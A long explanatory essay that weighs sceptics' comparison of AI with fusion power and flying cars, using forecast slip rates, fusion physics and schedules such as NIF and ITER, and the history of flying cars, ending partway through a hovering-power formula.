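# Fusion power, flying cars and other long-delayed technologies as a comparison for AI

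## The comparison between AI and technologies that never seem to arrive

Fusion power is electricity generated by joining light atomic nuclei, the reaction that heats the Sun. Physicists have worked on it since the 1950s, but no power station runs on it yet. Inventors had working prototypes of flying cars by the mid-1930s, but almost nobody owns one. Both have become standard examples of technologies that experts keep promising and nobody delivers. Many sceptics put artificial intelligence in the same group, saying that human-level AI is always about twenty years away.

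Human-level AI means, roughly, AI that can do most of the mental work humans do. The industry prefers the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The comparison with fusion is hard to test because people use it to make several different claims about at least two kinds of machine.

### What the sceptics argue

The simplest form of the argument is that the predicted arrival date keeps moving back. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Is the singularity right around the corner?* (2019), human-level AI has been twenty years away since the 1950s, much as fusion power and human exploration of Mars have been for several decades. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) also puts superhuman AI twenty years away and compares it to fusion. He reprints a 2005 review of a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The book had taken six weeks to reach him, about as long as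 his great-grandfather would have waited for the steamship, while anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes. This is a fair point against the idea that fast computers speed up everything else, but it has little bearing on whether computers will match human thinking.

Chambers (2026), in *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, makes the same comparison with a shorter wait, having read that the heads of AI companies now expect AGI within a few years. But fusion's reputation rests on predicted dates that keep getting later, and if the expected wait for AGI really has fallen from twenty years to between five and ten, its date has moved closer.

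The joke that fusion is thirty years away and always will be adapts an older quip about Brazil, the country of the future that always will be. People have made the same joke about soccer in America. Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* cites a 1990 BusinessWeek article in which the physicist Robert Park repeated the fusion joke as something people had been saying for a while, and added that the wait now looked more like sixty years. Peter Turchi, a physicist with sixty years in the field, wrote in Physics Today in 2022 that people once told the same thirty-year joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

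Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, offered a longer list in 2008 in response to the idea of a technological "singularity". IEEE Spectrum's special report *The Singularity* (2008) had just described this as an event that starts shortly after engineers build the first computer with greater-than-human intelligence, and continues as machines design better machines within weeks or days. Pinker saw no reason at all to expect it. In his childhood people had imagined domed cities, underwater cities, mile-high buildings, commuting by jet-pack and nuclear-powered cars, and none of them had arrived. He argued that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely, or even possible. That warning is hard to dispute, but his list is weak evidence about the odds, since he picked the items because they had failed.

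Some sceptics think the comparison is too kind to AI. World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* points out that fusion happens in every star and that physicists can produce it on Earth, though at a net loss of energy. Physicists also know what is stopping them. Without a star's gravity, they have to heat plasma (electrically charged gas) to between 100 and 150 million degrees and keep it there, and they lack the materials and tools to do so for long. AGI has no agreed definition, so nobody can say what the remaining obstacle is.

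One contributor to an online forum made the same point by asking which of two unnamed future technologies would arrive first. Scientists know the physical laws behind one and understand in detail what building it would take, but they have nothing comparable for the other. The first is commercial fusion and the second is AGI, so the contributor concluded that AGI is no closer than fusion and probably much further off. The contributor also gave fusion less than even odds of achieving a positive energy balance by 2035, the target date of ITER, the large international reactor project.

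One reader replied to the riddle that fusion has been easy for about seventy years, because hydrogen bombs do it, and that *controlled* fusion is the hard part. The reader argued that a reactor has to keep the reaction within narrow limits, whereas AGI, once achieved, would keep itself going, which makes it more like the bomb. The same reader also offered the counterargument that fusion sustains itself throughout the universe without anyone's help, while nobody has observed AGI in nature.

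The comparison with the hydrogen bomb is somewhat useful for predicting when AI will first work. It is less useful for predicting when people will rely on AI, because a business that pays for a machine is also paying for control over it. For that question, the fusion reactor is again the better comparison.

Another reader disputed the premise that well-understood technology comes first. In the 1930s Hitler planned a railway with tracks three metres apart to join the cities of Europe. It needed no new science but never ran, while Moon landings and smartphones did arrive. A third reader objected that the contributor had compared the cost of ITER with the cost of training a single AI model, when the proper comparison is with everything AI researchers spend on chips over the years it takes to build ITER. These objections show that knowing the physics of a machine is a poor guide to when it will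 arrive, since money and demand can matter more, but they don't show that AGI is near.

### Bad forecasts, hard problems and things that never come

People who joke that AI, like fusion power, is always decades away may mean that forecasters have a bad record, that the problem is harder than it looks, or that the technology will never come. These claims need different kinds of evidence, but people switch between them.

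Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, bases his argument on past promises. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports that he has heard for a quarter of a century that researchers would fix their systems' faults next year with a little more data. Checking a claim like his requires old forecasts with dates and a definition firm enough to decide whether the technology arrived. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge recognized the problem with vague forecasts in 1993, when he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. *How's that Singularity coming along?* quotes his admission that, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. Vinge therefore made his forecast checkable by saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Even a long run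 of wrong forecasts, though, is mainly evidence about forecasters. Electric propulsion, for example, once had the same reputation as fusion but is now used in flight.

One claim in the comparison is that the work itself is difficult. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts AGI "several major breakthroughs away" in Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, and rejects the view that larger language models and more computing power will get there. Yann LeCun, as Meta's chief AI scientist, was similarly blunt in rejecting that route in Fortune (2025). Neither was claiming that human-level AI is impossible. Their position would be supported if a specific ability, named in advance, stayed missing despite large increases in funding and computing power, and weakened if that ability appeared without the predicted breakthrough. A missed date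 is much weaker evidence, because a date can slip for lack of funds or because the person who gave it was trying to sell something.

The claim that a technology will never arrive is the strongest one, and waiting can't settle it, because for a long time the absence of flying cars fits "never" and "not yet" equally well. Supporting "never" requires showing that a law of nature forbids the technology, or that nobody will want it at any price its makers could charge. Most of Pinker's list seems to fall into the second category. No law of physics rules out a mile-high building, and people who badly need to fly over traffic can already hire a helicopter.

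It is difficult to argue that the laws of nature rule out human-level AI, and Pinker himself does not argue this. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) accepts that physical calculation can produce rational thought and that the brain's feats have a physical explanation. This also answers part of the complaint that fusion exists in nature and AGI does not. Human-level intelligence does exist in nature, in humans, although nature provides no example of it in a machine and no instructions for building one.

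*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) objects that AGI has no precise meaning and that its definitions tend to suit whoever is raising money for it. If this is right, people will disagree, perhaps for years, about whether AGI has arrived. That is a real difficulty, but it would not stop a machine from doing a particular job.

### Human-level AI and the intelligence explosion

The idea Pinker criticized in 2008 went beyond a machine that thinks as well as a person. The statistician I. J. Good had described it in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The term now covers any self-reinforcing speed-up in which AI systems improve AI systems. It continues only if each improvement leads on average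 to at least one more, which may not happen if every step is harder than the last.

Someone can therefore doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion and still be confident that human-level AI will arrive. In a 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers, 29% thought the argument for an explosion was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chances were about even, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The survey is old for this field, and by July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was saying "we are now in the singularity".

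The writer Kevin Kelly uses fusion to argue against "thinkism", his name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. No AI, he argues, could read the record of past nuclear experiments and come up with working fusion in a day, because some of the necessary knowledge is not in the record and somebody still has to find it out. The objection concerns how fast an intelligence explosion could change the physical world. It does not count against human-level AI, since human physicists cannot work out a reactor in a day by thought alone either.

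People define even the smaller target, AGI, differently. OpenAI's charter, which Hanna and Bender quote, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has said that AGI is already here, but R&D World notes that he meant an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sets the bar at all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to come up with a new theory of physics on the level of general relativity or a new genre of art, plus an athlete's physical skill. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compares two of Hassabis's forecasts. In January 2026 Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, and a few months later he said it would arrive in 2030, give or take a year. Marcus agrees with the longer estimate.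 A reader commenting on the piece compared AGI to fusion, which the reader said will always be five to ten years away.

An intelligence explosion could begin without AGI in Hassabis's sense. It would require machines that are good at AI research, but they would not have to paint like Picasso or play tennis.

### Stages of arrival and the slip rate

Technologies arrive in stages: a demonstration, when the technology works once; a product, when somebody pays for it; and mass use, when it is common. Flying cars were demonstrated before the Second World War and have not come near mass use. If a forecaster uses "arrival" to mean the first stage and a critic uses it to mean the last, they can argue for decades about whether a technology has arrived while agreeing on the facts.

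Once the stage and the definition are fixed, the joke about fusion becomes something one can measure. The slip rate is the change in the forecast arrival date divided by the time between the two forecasts:

slip rate = (new arrival date − old arrival date) ÷ (years between the forecasts)

Suppose engineers in 2000 expect household robots to go on sale in 2020. If they still expect 2020 when asked again in 2010, the slip rate is 0 and the robots are on schedule. If they now expect 2030, the date has moved back ten years in ten years, so the slip rate is 1 and the robots are still 20 years away. If they expect 2015, the date has moved five years earlier, and the slip rate is −0.5. A receding technology is one whose slip rate stays near 1.

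An answer of 2025 gives a slip rate of 0.5. The remaining wait is fifteen years, but at that rate it shrinks by only half a year for every year that passes, so the robots would take thirty years and go on sale in 2040. In general, if the slip rate stays constant below 1, the true wait is the forecast wait divided by one minus the slip rate. If it stays at 1, the formula divides by zero because the forecast wait never shrinks, and the technology never arrives.

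Fusion's reputation is worse than the joke suggests. Turchi recalls that when the research programmes were ten years old the reactor was ten years away, after twenty years it was twenty years away, and so on. The expected date therefore moved from year 20 of the programmes to year 40 in ten years, a slip rate of 2. In published estimates, the date slipped more slowly. Shutaro Takeda, who reviewed 45 publications on the subject, told Gizmodo that fusion had gone from 28.3 years away to 17.8 over two decades, a slip rate of a little under 0.5.

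Two remarks by one person a few months apart, like those of Hassabis, are not enough to calculate a slip rate. Many forecasts over many years are better, provided the forecasters were all predicting the same thing.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

A reference class is the set of past cases used to judge a new one. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that set. If experts had once expected a hundred technologies within twenty years, and thirty had arrived on time, the base rate would be 30%, and a new technology with nothing special about it would have roughly the same odds. But it is hard to choose the right set, and one made up of Pinker's five items gives a base rate of zero.

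Fusion's own pioneers made the opposite mistake, comparing it to a technology that had arrived quickly. Nuclear fission had gone from a laboratory demonstration to submarines and small reactors within a few years, and in the 1950s researchers thought fusion would follow the same course. Fission must have looked like an excellent reference class, since it is closer to fusion than fusion is to AI. Dennis Whyte, a physicist at MIT, says in Inside Science's *Fusion in the Early Years* (2017) that people expected fusion in something like five years. Researchers had measured how often nuclei fuse but underestimated how hard the rest of the physics would be to understand.

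The roboticist Rodney Brooks compares AGI with driverless cars, which are a closer match than fusion or flying cars because driving is a task for AI. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, had said that driverless cars would spread onto the roads over 30 to 50 years, and Brooks took that as a reality check on AGI as well. His conclusion therefore depends on a forecast about cars that may turn out wrong.

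Comparing AI only with fusion and flying cars would repeat Pinker's mistake, so the comparison also needs technologies with different outcomes. Fusion and flying cars are included because sceptics cite them, and both are still delayed. Solar electricity and extreme-ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine circuits on computer chips, also missed their early dates but eventually arrived. Driverless cars have partly arrived, with passengers paying for rides in some cities but no service in most of the world. Five cases are far too few for a base rate, but they are enough to show what delayed each technology and what changed before the two late ones arrived.

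## Fusion power

Fusion is a good first case because physicists can state in numbers what a fusion reactor has to do. One can therefore compare seventy years of forecast dates with measurements from the same period.

### Temperature, density and time

Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so a reactor has to heat its fuel until the nuclei collide hard enough to fuse, and often enough to release more energy than the heating uses. Most projects use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because they fuse at the lowest temperature, about 150 million °C. Each reaction produces a helium nucleus and a neutron. The helium nucleus carries a fifth of the energy and, because it is charged, can stay in the plasma and keep it hot. The neutron carries the other four-fifths out of the plasma.

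In 1955 J. D. Lawson, of Britain's Atomic Energy Research Establishment, worked out the conditions a plasma must meet to produce useful fusion power. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) retrace and extend his argument in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. The argument depends on the plasma's temperature T, its density n (nuclei per cubic metre) and its energy confinement time τ, which is roughly how long it would hold its heat if the heating stopped. Their product is called the triple product. The energy gain, Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel. Breakeven is Q = 1. At ignition the plasma keeps itself hot without outside heating, so Q is infinite.

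In a plasma that burns steadily, the heat coming in equals the heat going out. Outside heaters and the helium nuclei supply heat, and the plasma loses it by leakage and by radiation. Setting gains equal to losses and solving for the triple product gives:

n × T × τ = 3T² ÷ [(0.2 + 1/Q) × R × E/4 − C√T]

R is how readily nuclei fuse at temperature T, E is the energy one reaction releases, and C√T is the loss through radiation. The 0.2 is the share of E that the helium carries.

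A thin plasma can make up for its low density by holding its heat longer, but neither higher density nor more time can make up for too low a temperature. Below about 50 million degrees, the plasma loses more heat through radiation than it gains from the helium that fusion produces. Compressing the fuel doesn't help, because doubling the density quadruples both the heat lost and the heat gained.

For deuterium and tritium, breakeven (Q = 1) requires a triple product of at least 4.6 × 10²⁰ kiloelectronvolt-seconds per cubic metre, and ignition requires 2.9 × 10²¹, about six times as much. At breakeven, the heaters supply as much power as the fusion reactions release, and the helium from the reactions adds another fifth, so the total heating is 1.2 times the fusion power. At ignition, only the helium heats the plasma, at 0.2 times the fusion power, so the plasma has to hold its heat about six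 times as well.

Researchers have pursued fusion in two ways. A tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber ringed with magnets, holds a low-density plasma for as long as possible. A laser machine compresses a tiny capsule of fuel to very high density so that some of it fuses before the capsule flies apart.

### The shot of December 2022

So far only a laser machine has passed breakeven. On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fired its 192 beams into a small metal can, which filled with X-rays. The X-rays blasted the surface off a fuel capsule inside, which made the rest of the capsule implode, and a hot spot in the middle ignited and burned outwards. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024), which runs the facility, reports that the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) and the fuel released 3.15 MJ, a little under one kilowatt-hour, so Q was about 1.5.

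The gain depends on which energy input is counted. According to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone*, only about 0.25 MJ reached the capsule. Michael Campbell, who led the facility's construction until 1999, pointed out that the gain was around 10 by that measure. But the laser drew about 300 MJ from the grid, so the fusion energy was about 1% of the electricity used. *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023) gives a higher figure for the draw, more than 300 to 400 MJ. A speaker at the official announcement said the laser was designed to put as much energy on the target as possible, not to be efficient (Rev, 2022).

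The 1% figure overstates the electrical return, because the 3.15 MJ was released as heat. A steam turbine that converts 40% of it would produce 1.26 MJ of electricity, or about 0.4% of what the laser drew. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists a later NIF shot, in April 2025, that released 8.6 MJ for 2.1 MJ of laser energy, a Q of 4.13. If the laser drew as much electricity as in 2022, the energy released was still less than 3% of the electricity used.

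### Why breakeven is not a power station

Lawson thought an energy gain of 2 would make a useful reactor. In their earlier paper Wurzel and Hsu put the practical requirement at about 20 for magnetic machines and about 100 for lasers. Their reasoning starts from the electricity a plant has to feed back into its own heating. For each unit fed back, the amount left to sell is:

electricity sold ÷ electricity fed back = 0.4 × e × (Q + 1) − 1

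Here 0.4 is the share of heat that a steam turbine turns into electricity, and e is the share of the recycled electricity that becomes heating or laser light. If e is 0.5, a cautious figure for a magnetic machine, the result at Q = 1 is −0.6, so the plant loses 60% of the electricity it feeds in. The same plant can just power itself at Q = 4, and at Q = 20 it sells about three units of electricity for every unit it recycles. A plant whose laser turns 10% of its electricity into light, a far higher share than NIF's laser does, needs a Q of 24 to power itself.

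Lasers also have to fire much more often. Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory told Gizmodo in May 2026 that NIF fires one to three times a day, while a power plant would need about ten shots a second. Repeating NIF's best shot at that rate would produce 86 megawatts of heat, but a 500-megawatt power station needs roughly 1,250 megawatts of heat.

The fuel is another difficulty. Seawater contains plenty of deuterium, but tritium is so rare in nature that a plant would have to make its own. It would do this by surrounding the plasma with a "blanket" containing lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. The blanket would also have to capture the neutrons' energy as heat and carry it to the turbine. *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI* (Becker, 2025) reports that nobody has built a full-scale blanket. The plasma physicist Daniel Jassby told Becker that in 75 years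 of research nobody had turned fusion neutrons into any electricity at all, let alone more than the machine used.

The same neutrons make the reactor's wall porous and weak, so operators would have to keep shutting the reactor down to replace parts. Engineers need years of tests to find materials that last, and in 2025 no facility could expose samples to the conditions inside a working reactor.

Researchers disagree about the biggest obstacle to fusion power and about how much of the remaining work is science. Gleason told Gizmodo that the biggest obstacle was materials, whereas Shutaro Takeda, who co-founded a fusion company, thought it was getting all the parts to work together. Tammy Ma, a leading scientist at NIF, rejects the common claim that only engineering remains. NIF had achieved ignition ten times by May 2026, but Ma had told Becker a year earlier that not every attempt succeeded.

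### Seventy years of forecast dates

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades, or by 1975. In 1968 David Rose expected full-scale development to begin within five years and fusion to reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, between about 1993 and 2003, according to a magazine report from the time that Temming reprints in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*. Fumento (2017) recalls in *State of the Union* that President Jimmy Carter signed a law in 1980 setting a national goal of having a demonstration plant running at the turn of the century.

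Those last two dates don't fit the joke. Rose in 1968 and Congress in 1980 pointed to roughly the same year, so the slip rate between them was near zero. The comparison is loose, because it sets a goal against a forecast and a demonstration plant against a commercial one. But anyone who checked in 1980 whether fusion was receding would have found it roughly on schedule, and twenty years later the date passed with no plant.

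Shorter-term forecasts were also too optimistic. In 1988 two British fusion scientists, Paul Thomas and Mike Key, said that the next generation of experiments should be able to demonstrate ignition. Thirty years later, Thomas told Windridge (*Nuclear fusion*, 2018) that the optimism had been "rather thoroughly dissipated" because people had underestimated both the scale of the work and the difficulty of paying for it. In 2014 the aerospace company Lockheed Martin announced plans for a reactor small enough to fit in a shipping container, with a prototype within five years and an operational device within another five. Fumento found that three years later the project had got little further than a confinement experiment.

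The National Ignition Facility (NIF) was supposed to open in 2003 and cost $1 billion. It began operating in 2009, after costing at least $4 billion. Its managers aimed for ignition in 2010, then in 2012, and it passed breakeven in 2022. A retired Livermore physicist had predicted in 1995 that NIF would fail, and by 2016 the US Department of Energy was questioning whether it could reach ignition in its existing configuration. The physicist was wrong, although NIF reached ignition with a more energetic laser than the original design.

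ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, has the longest run of published schedules. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev started the project in 1985, and the partners signed a formal agreement to build it in 2006. Fumento gives the original plan as first plasma in 2020 and full fusion in 2023. In 2016 the project moved these dates to 2025 and 2035, and the estimated cost had by then quadrupled to €20 billion. In 2024 it moved full fusion to 2039, and ITER's managers now expect to complete the machine around 2034. Between the 2016 and 2024 schedules, full fusion slipped four years in eight, a slip rate of 0.5. If "first plasma" and "complete" mean about the same thing, the machine's first operation slipped about nine years in the same period, a rate slightly above 1.

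### Has the date stopped moving?

*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) reviews 45 publications from 1986 to 2022. These give a broader view of what fusion researchers expected than a few well-known predictions can. The paper concludes with four figures, at ten-year intervals, for how far away the first plant to supply a grid was. The implied dates and slip rates follow from these figures by arithmetic.

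| Year | Years away | Implied date | Slip rate over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 | – |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 | 1.9 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 | 0.95 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 | 0 |

In the first decade, the predicted date for fusion power slipped by almost two years for every year that passed, about the rate implied by Turchi's recollection that the wait always equalled the age of the programme. In the second decade it slipped by about one year per year, as in the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away. In the third decade the predicted date did not change.

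The evidence does not support such a regular pattern. The four figures are points on a parabola that the review fits to all its estimates for demonstration plants, not averages of what scientists said in those years. They appear to belong to 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022, which would make every implied date a year earlier. On a parabola, the slip rate must change by the same amount each decade, so the even steps from 1.9 to 0.95 to 0 come from the choice of curve. If the curve is extended, the wait reaches zero in about 2031, roughly a decade before the date that the last figure implies.

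The early part of the curve is also based on very little data. The review lists only one pre-2000 estimate for a demonstration plant, a 1989 remark that fusion was 10 or 20 years away.

About a dozen of the forecasts in the review are versions of the joke that "fusion is always 30 years away", some with the number changed to 40 or 50. The review records an estimate of 50 years from a 2011 book whose summary says it sets out to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. Takeda and colleagues defend counting these as forecasts by arguing that whoever repeats a number probably agrees with it. But the usual number in their list went from 50 in the 1990s and 2000s to 30 by the late 2010s, so some of the apparent progress, mainly in the estimates for commercial plants, is a change in the wording of the joke.

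The review also fits straight lines, which assume that expectations changed at a constant rate. These fits are not statistically significant. If expectations had not changed at all, chance alone would produce slopes this steep about one time in five for demonstration plants and one time in six for commercial ones. The review is also inconsistent about which slope is steeper. One sentence attributes the faster improvement to the first plant, but the next sentence and the table attribute it to commercial plants. According to the table, the slip rates are about 0.75 for demonstration plants and 0.57 for commercial ones, but the data can't rule out a rate of 1, at which fusion always stays the same number of years away, as in the joke. The curved fits are statistically significant, though they use the same entries.

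Estimates of when fusion power will arrive, made in the few years before 2023, cluster around 2040. The predicted date seems to have stopped moving later, though it also held steady between 1968 and 1980.

### Dollars rather than years

Many people in the field say that the wait for fusion power has always depended on how much money was spent on it. They usually cite a 1976 plan by the US Energy Research and Development Administration, which set out five levels of funding instead of a single date. The highest led to a demonstration plant in about 1990, and a more moderate one in about 2005. The lowest, a roughly constant budget, had no date because the money would never be enough to build the plant. Actual spending rose for a few years and then fell below even the lowest level.

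Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, makes the same argument about the decades since. Funding surged during the energy crisis of the 1970s and collapsed when oil became cheap in the late 1980s, and for twenty years nobody invested enough to solve the remaining problems. Britain announced in 1988 that it would cut its fusion budget by a quarter. Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion company, told Gizmodo that many researchers left the field when funding fell, taking their practical experience with them, and did not come back when the money returned. Both have an interest in this explanation, since Paz-Soldan directs a fusion research centre and Romero Talamás needs investors, but the cuts did happen.

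The 1976 planners aren't to blame for the lack of a fusion plant in 1990, since they stated the cost and nobody provided the money. But their plan doesn't show that the plant would have worked if it had been funded. The best tokamak of 1976 had reached a triple product of 3.2 × 10¹⁸, about 1/140 of the minimum for breakeven, so the planners were setting dates for machines that needed plasma conditions nobody had yet produced.

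A shortage of money can't explain all of fusion's delay, because the two largest projects that did get money were also late. The National Ignition Facility received four times its original budget and still reached ignition twelve years after its first target. ITER's costs rose fourfold while its schedule slipped. Some of this delay may also be the fault of politicians who paid late or in the wrong order.

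The shortage of funding had causes beyond bad luck. Governments paid for fusion when they feared running out of fuel and lost interest when the fear passed, since coal, oil and gas already met demand. A fusion programme also has nothing to sell until it works, whereas buyers could start using solar power in small amounts while it was still expensive. A forecaster in 1976 who wanted to say when fusion would arrive, rather than when it could, therefore had to predict the budget as well as the physics. The argument that fusion was a "number of dollars away" is a good defence of the physicists, but it does little to defend the forecast.

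### A measure that rose for decades

The physicists can also point to how fast the machines improved while fusion was becoming a joke. In the data from Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 paper, the tokamak record starts with the Soviet T-3, which reached a triple product of 2.0 × 10¹⁶ in 1969. The American Alcator C reached 1.2 × 10²⁰ in 1984. In 1995 the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton reached 7.9 × 10²⁰, almost 40,000 times the T-3's figure. Over those 26 years, the triple product doubled about every twenty months on average. Someone who extrapolated that trend in 1995 would have expected ignition within about four years.

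TFTR's triple product was still the record for tokamaks in 2025. The next step needed a much bigger machine, ITER, with a projected triple product about nine times TFTR's, but ITER was late. Older machines continued to do useful work. In 2023, the Joint European Torus (JET), in England, released 69 MJ of fusion energy in a single experiment, far more than any NIF shot, but with a Q of only 0.37. Its researchers were practising for ITER, not trying to break the record for gain.

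The triple product is also an imperfect guide to Q. TFTR's record triple product exceeded the theoretical minimum for breakeven, but that shot's Q was 0.16. The minimum applies to an ideal plasma at about 160 million degrees, and TFTR's nuclei were at about 500 million. JET reached the highest Q of any tokamak, about 0.64, in 1997 with a lower triple product than TFTR's. At NIF, the triple product hardly changed between a shot in 2017 and another in August 2021, but the temperature more than doubled and Q rose from 0.03 to 0.69, because the fuel had begun to heat itself.

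An important measure of plasma behaviour improved by a factor of tens of thousands, but no customer received any electricity. The measure did not cover tritium, the reactor walls or the price of the plant, which Wurzel and Hsu count as equally important. Improvement in a measure is good evidence that a product is near only if the measure includes the remaining obstacles.

### ITER, Helion and Commonwealth in 2026

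ITER will not generate electricity even if it meets its present schedule. Becker puts the first power plant based on its results in the 2050s at the earliest. Private companies promise to be much quicker, but they have already missed some of their own target dates.

Helion, an American company in which Sam Altman is a major investor, said in late 2021 that it would demonstrate net electricity from fusion by 2024, but it didn't. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion power by 2028, and in May 2025 it said it was still on track. Its design avoids some of the obstacles described above, because it doesn't use deuterium and tritium and aims to draw electricity directly from the expanding plasma, without a steam turbine. A machine that recovers 95% of its energy and reuses it with 90% efficiency could in principle produce net electricity at a Q of only 0.5. However, Helion plans to fuse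 deuterium with helium-3, a harder reaction for which the lowest triple product at breakeven is nearly fifty times as high as for deuterium and tritium. The company has published so little about its system that outside experts declined to tell Becker whether it could work.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, in Massachusetts, is building a more conventional machine. Its SPARC tokamak uses the same physics as ITER but has much stronger magnets, so it can be about 24 feet across, compared with 100 for ITER. The smaller size concentrates the heat, and SPARC will run for only about 30 seconds at a time. In Los Angeles Times' *The ‘Power Move’* (2026), a promotional article, the company's marketing chief, Joe Paluska, called the thirty-year joke a myth and said that fusion was "actually two years away". He meant switching on SPARC, which has no blanket and will not produce electricity. The joke was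 about power stations, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) promises its first, ARC in Virginia, for the early 2030s.

SPARC's own date looks tight. In May 2025 the company expected to complete the machine in 2026. In January 2026 Paluska said that it was about 70% complete and would start up in 2027, and the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, told Zawya that he expected it to pass breakeven that year (*Fusion could anchor future clean energy mix, says CFS CEO*). Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* reported that it was about 80% complete by the end of July and that Mumgaard had no update on the completion date. At that rate, ten percentage points in a little under seven months, SPARC would be finished around September 2027, though such percentages are rough and the last part of a project may go faster or slower. In August Shankland (2026) still predicted,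 in the company blog post *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, that SPARC would be the next machine after NIF to achieve net fusion energy.

Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, told Becker that a fusion machine usually needs 10 to 15 years of operation to get near its best performance. Earlier machines fit his estimate. TFTR took 13 years from its start to reach its record triple product, JET took 14 to reach its best Q, and NIF took 13 to pass breakeven. If SPARC starts in 2027 and follows the same pattern, it will reach its best performance in about 2040. It may pass breakeven sooner, since Commonwealth says it designed the machine conservatively. But the company plans to have ARC on the grid in the early 2030s, when SPARC will have been running for only a few years.

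A lack of money explains fusion's delays less well than it used to. Commonwealth has raised $4 billion, which it estimates is 30% of all the capital the fusion industry has raised, so the total is about $13 billion. If money was the main obstacle, target dates set since that funding arrived should be more reliable than earlier ones, but Helion missed its 2024 date.

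## Flying cars

A flying car, in the original sense, is a single vehicle that travels on roads and also flies. Builders had a working one by 1936, whereas fusion researchers have never had a machine that could power a grid. In March of that year a test pilot flew the AC-35, a small aircraft with a free-spinning rotor, and in October he drove it to the main entrance of the Commerce Building in Washington.

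### The Aerocar and its customers

Moulton Taylor, a former American naval officer, came closest to a product with his Aerocar, which he first flew in 1949. On the road it towed its wings and tail, and one person could turn it into an aircraft in five minutes. It carried two people, drove at up to 60 miles per hour and cruised in the air at about 100. In 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Administration, then the American aviation regulator, certified the design, which cleared it for production. The manufacturer Ling-Temco-Vought agreed to mass-produce the Aerocar if Taylor could get 500 orders. He got about half that many, and only about six Aerocars were ever built.

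The first Aerocars cost $12,000, about $7,000 more than the cheapest light aircraft of 1951. For the same money, a buyer could have had a light aircraft and several ordinary cars. A flying car was also worse at both jobs, because an aircraft has to be light and a car has to survive knocks. A startled horse once damaged the wing of an Aerocar that had landed on a country road, and the aircraft flew on to Boston with the wing patched with a flattened five-gallon can.

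### Promises since Henry Ford

Henry Ford unveiled a single-seat aeroplane in 1926, and newspapers treated it as a Model T for the air. He abandoned it after a pilot died in one in 1928. In 1940 he predicted that a combined aeroplane and motor car was coming, though he acknowledged that people might smile at the idea. He gave no date, so the prediction can't be proved wrong.

In 1933 Eugene Vidal, the government's head of civil aviation, proposed a $700 aeroplane for ordinary families. The programme that followed led to a prototype, the AC-35, which never went into production. At the end of the Second World War, officials and manufacturers expected Americans to own hundreds of thousands of private aircraft within a decade or so. The aircraft company Convair planned to sell 160,000 cars with detachable wings, but dropped the idea after a prototype crashed in 1947. American factories delivered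 about 35,000 light aircraft in 1946 but only about 3,400 in 1949.

Later promises also went unmet. Paul Moller began work on vertical take-off cars in the late 1960s, but none flew freely above the cushion of air near the ground. In 2009 the Pentagon's research agency started a $65 million programme to develop a four-person flying car by 2015, but cancelled it in 2013. The Slovak company AeroMobil said in 2014 that it would announce its first flying roadster in 2017, and the Dutch company PAL-V planned to launch its road-going gyrocopter in 2020. Neither company has put its vehicle into mass production. Another Slovak company, Klein Vision, obtained an aircraft certificate for its AirCar in 2022, reaching roughly the stage Taylor had reached in 1956.

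### The power needed to hover

The Aerocar needed a runway, so its owner had to drive to one airfield and away from another. A car that could rise from a driveway would be far more useful, but hovering takes a great deal of power. A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air downwards. If the rotor is small, it has to push the air faster to get the same lift, and faster air carries away more energy. For a thrust T, air density ρ and total rotor area A, the air passes through the rotors at a speed of:

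v = √(T ÷ (2 × ρ × A))

The least power that can hold the aircraft up is the thrust multiplied by that speed:

P = T × v = T^(3/2) ÷ √(2 × ρ × A)

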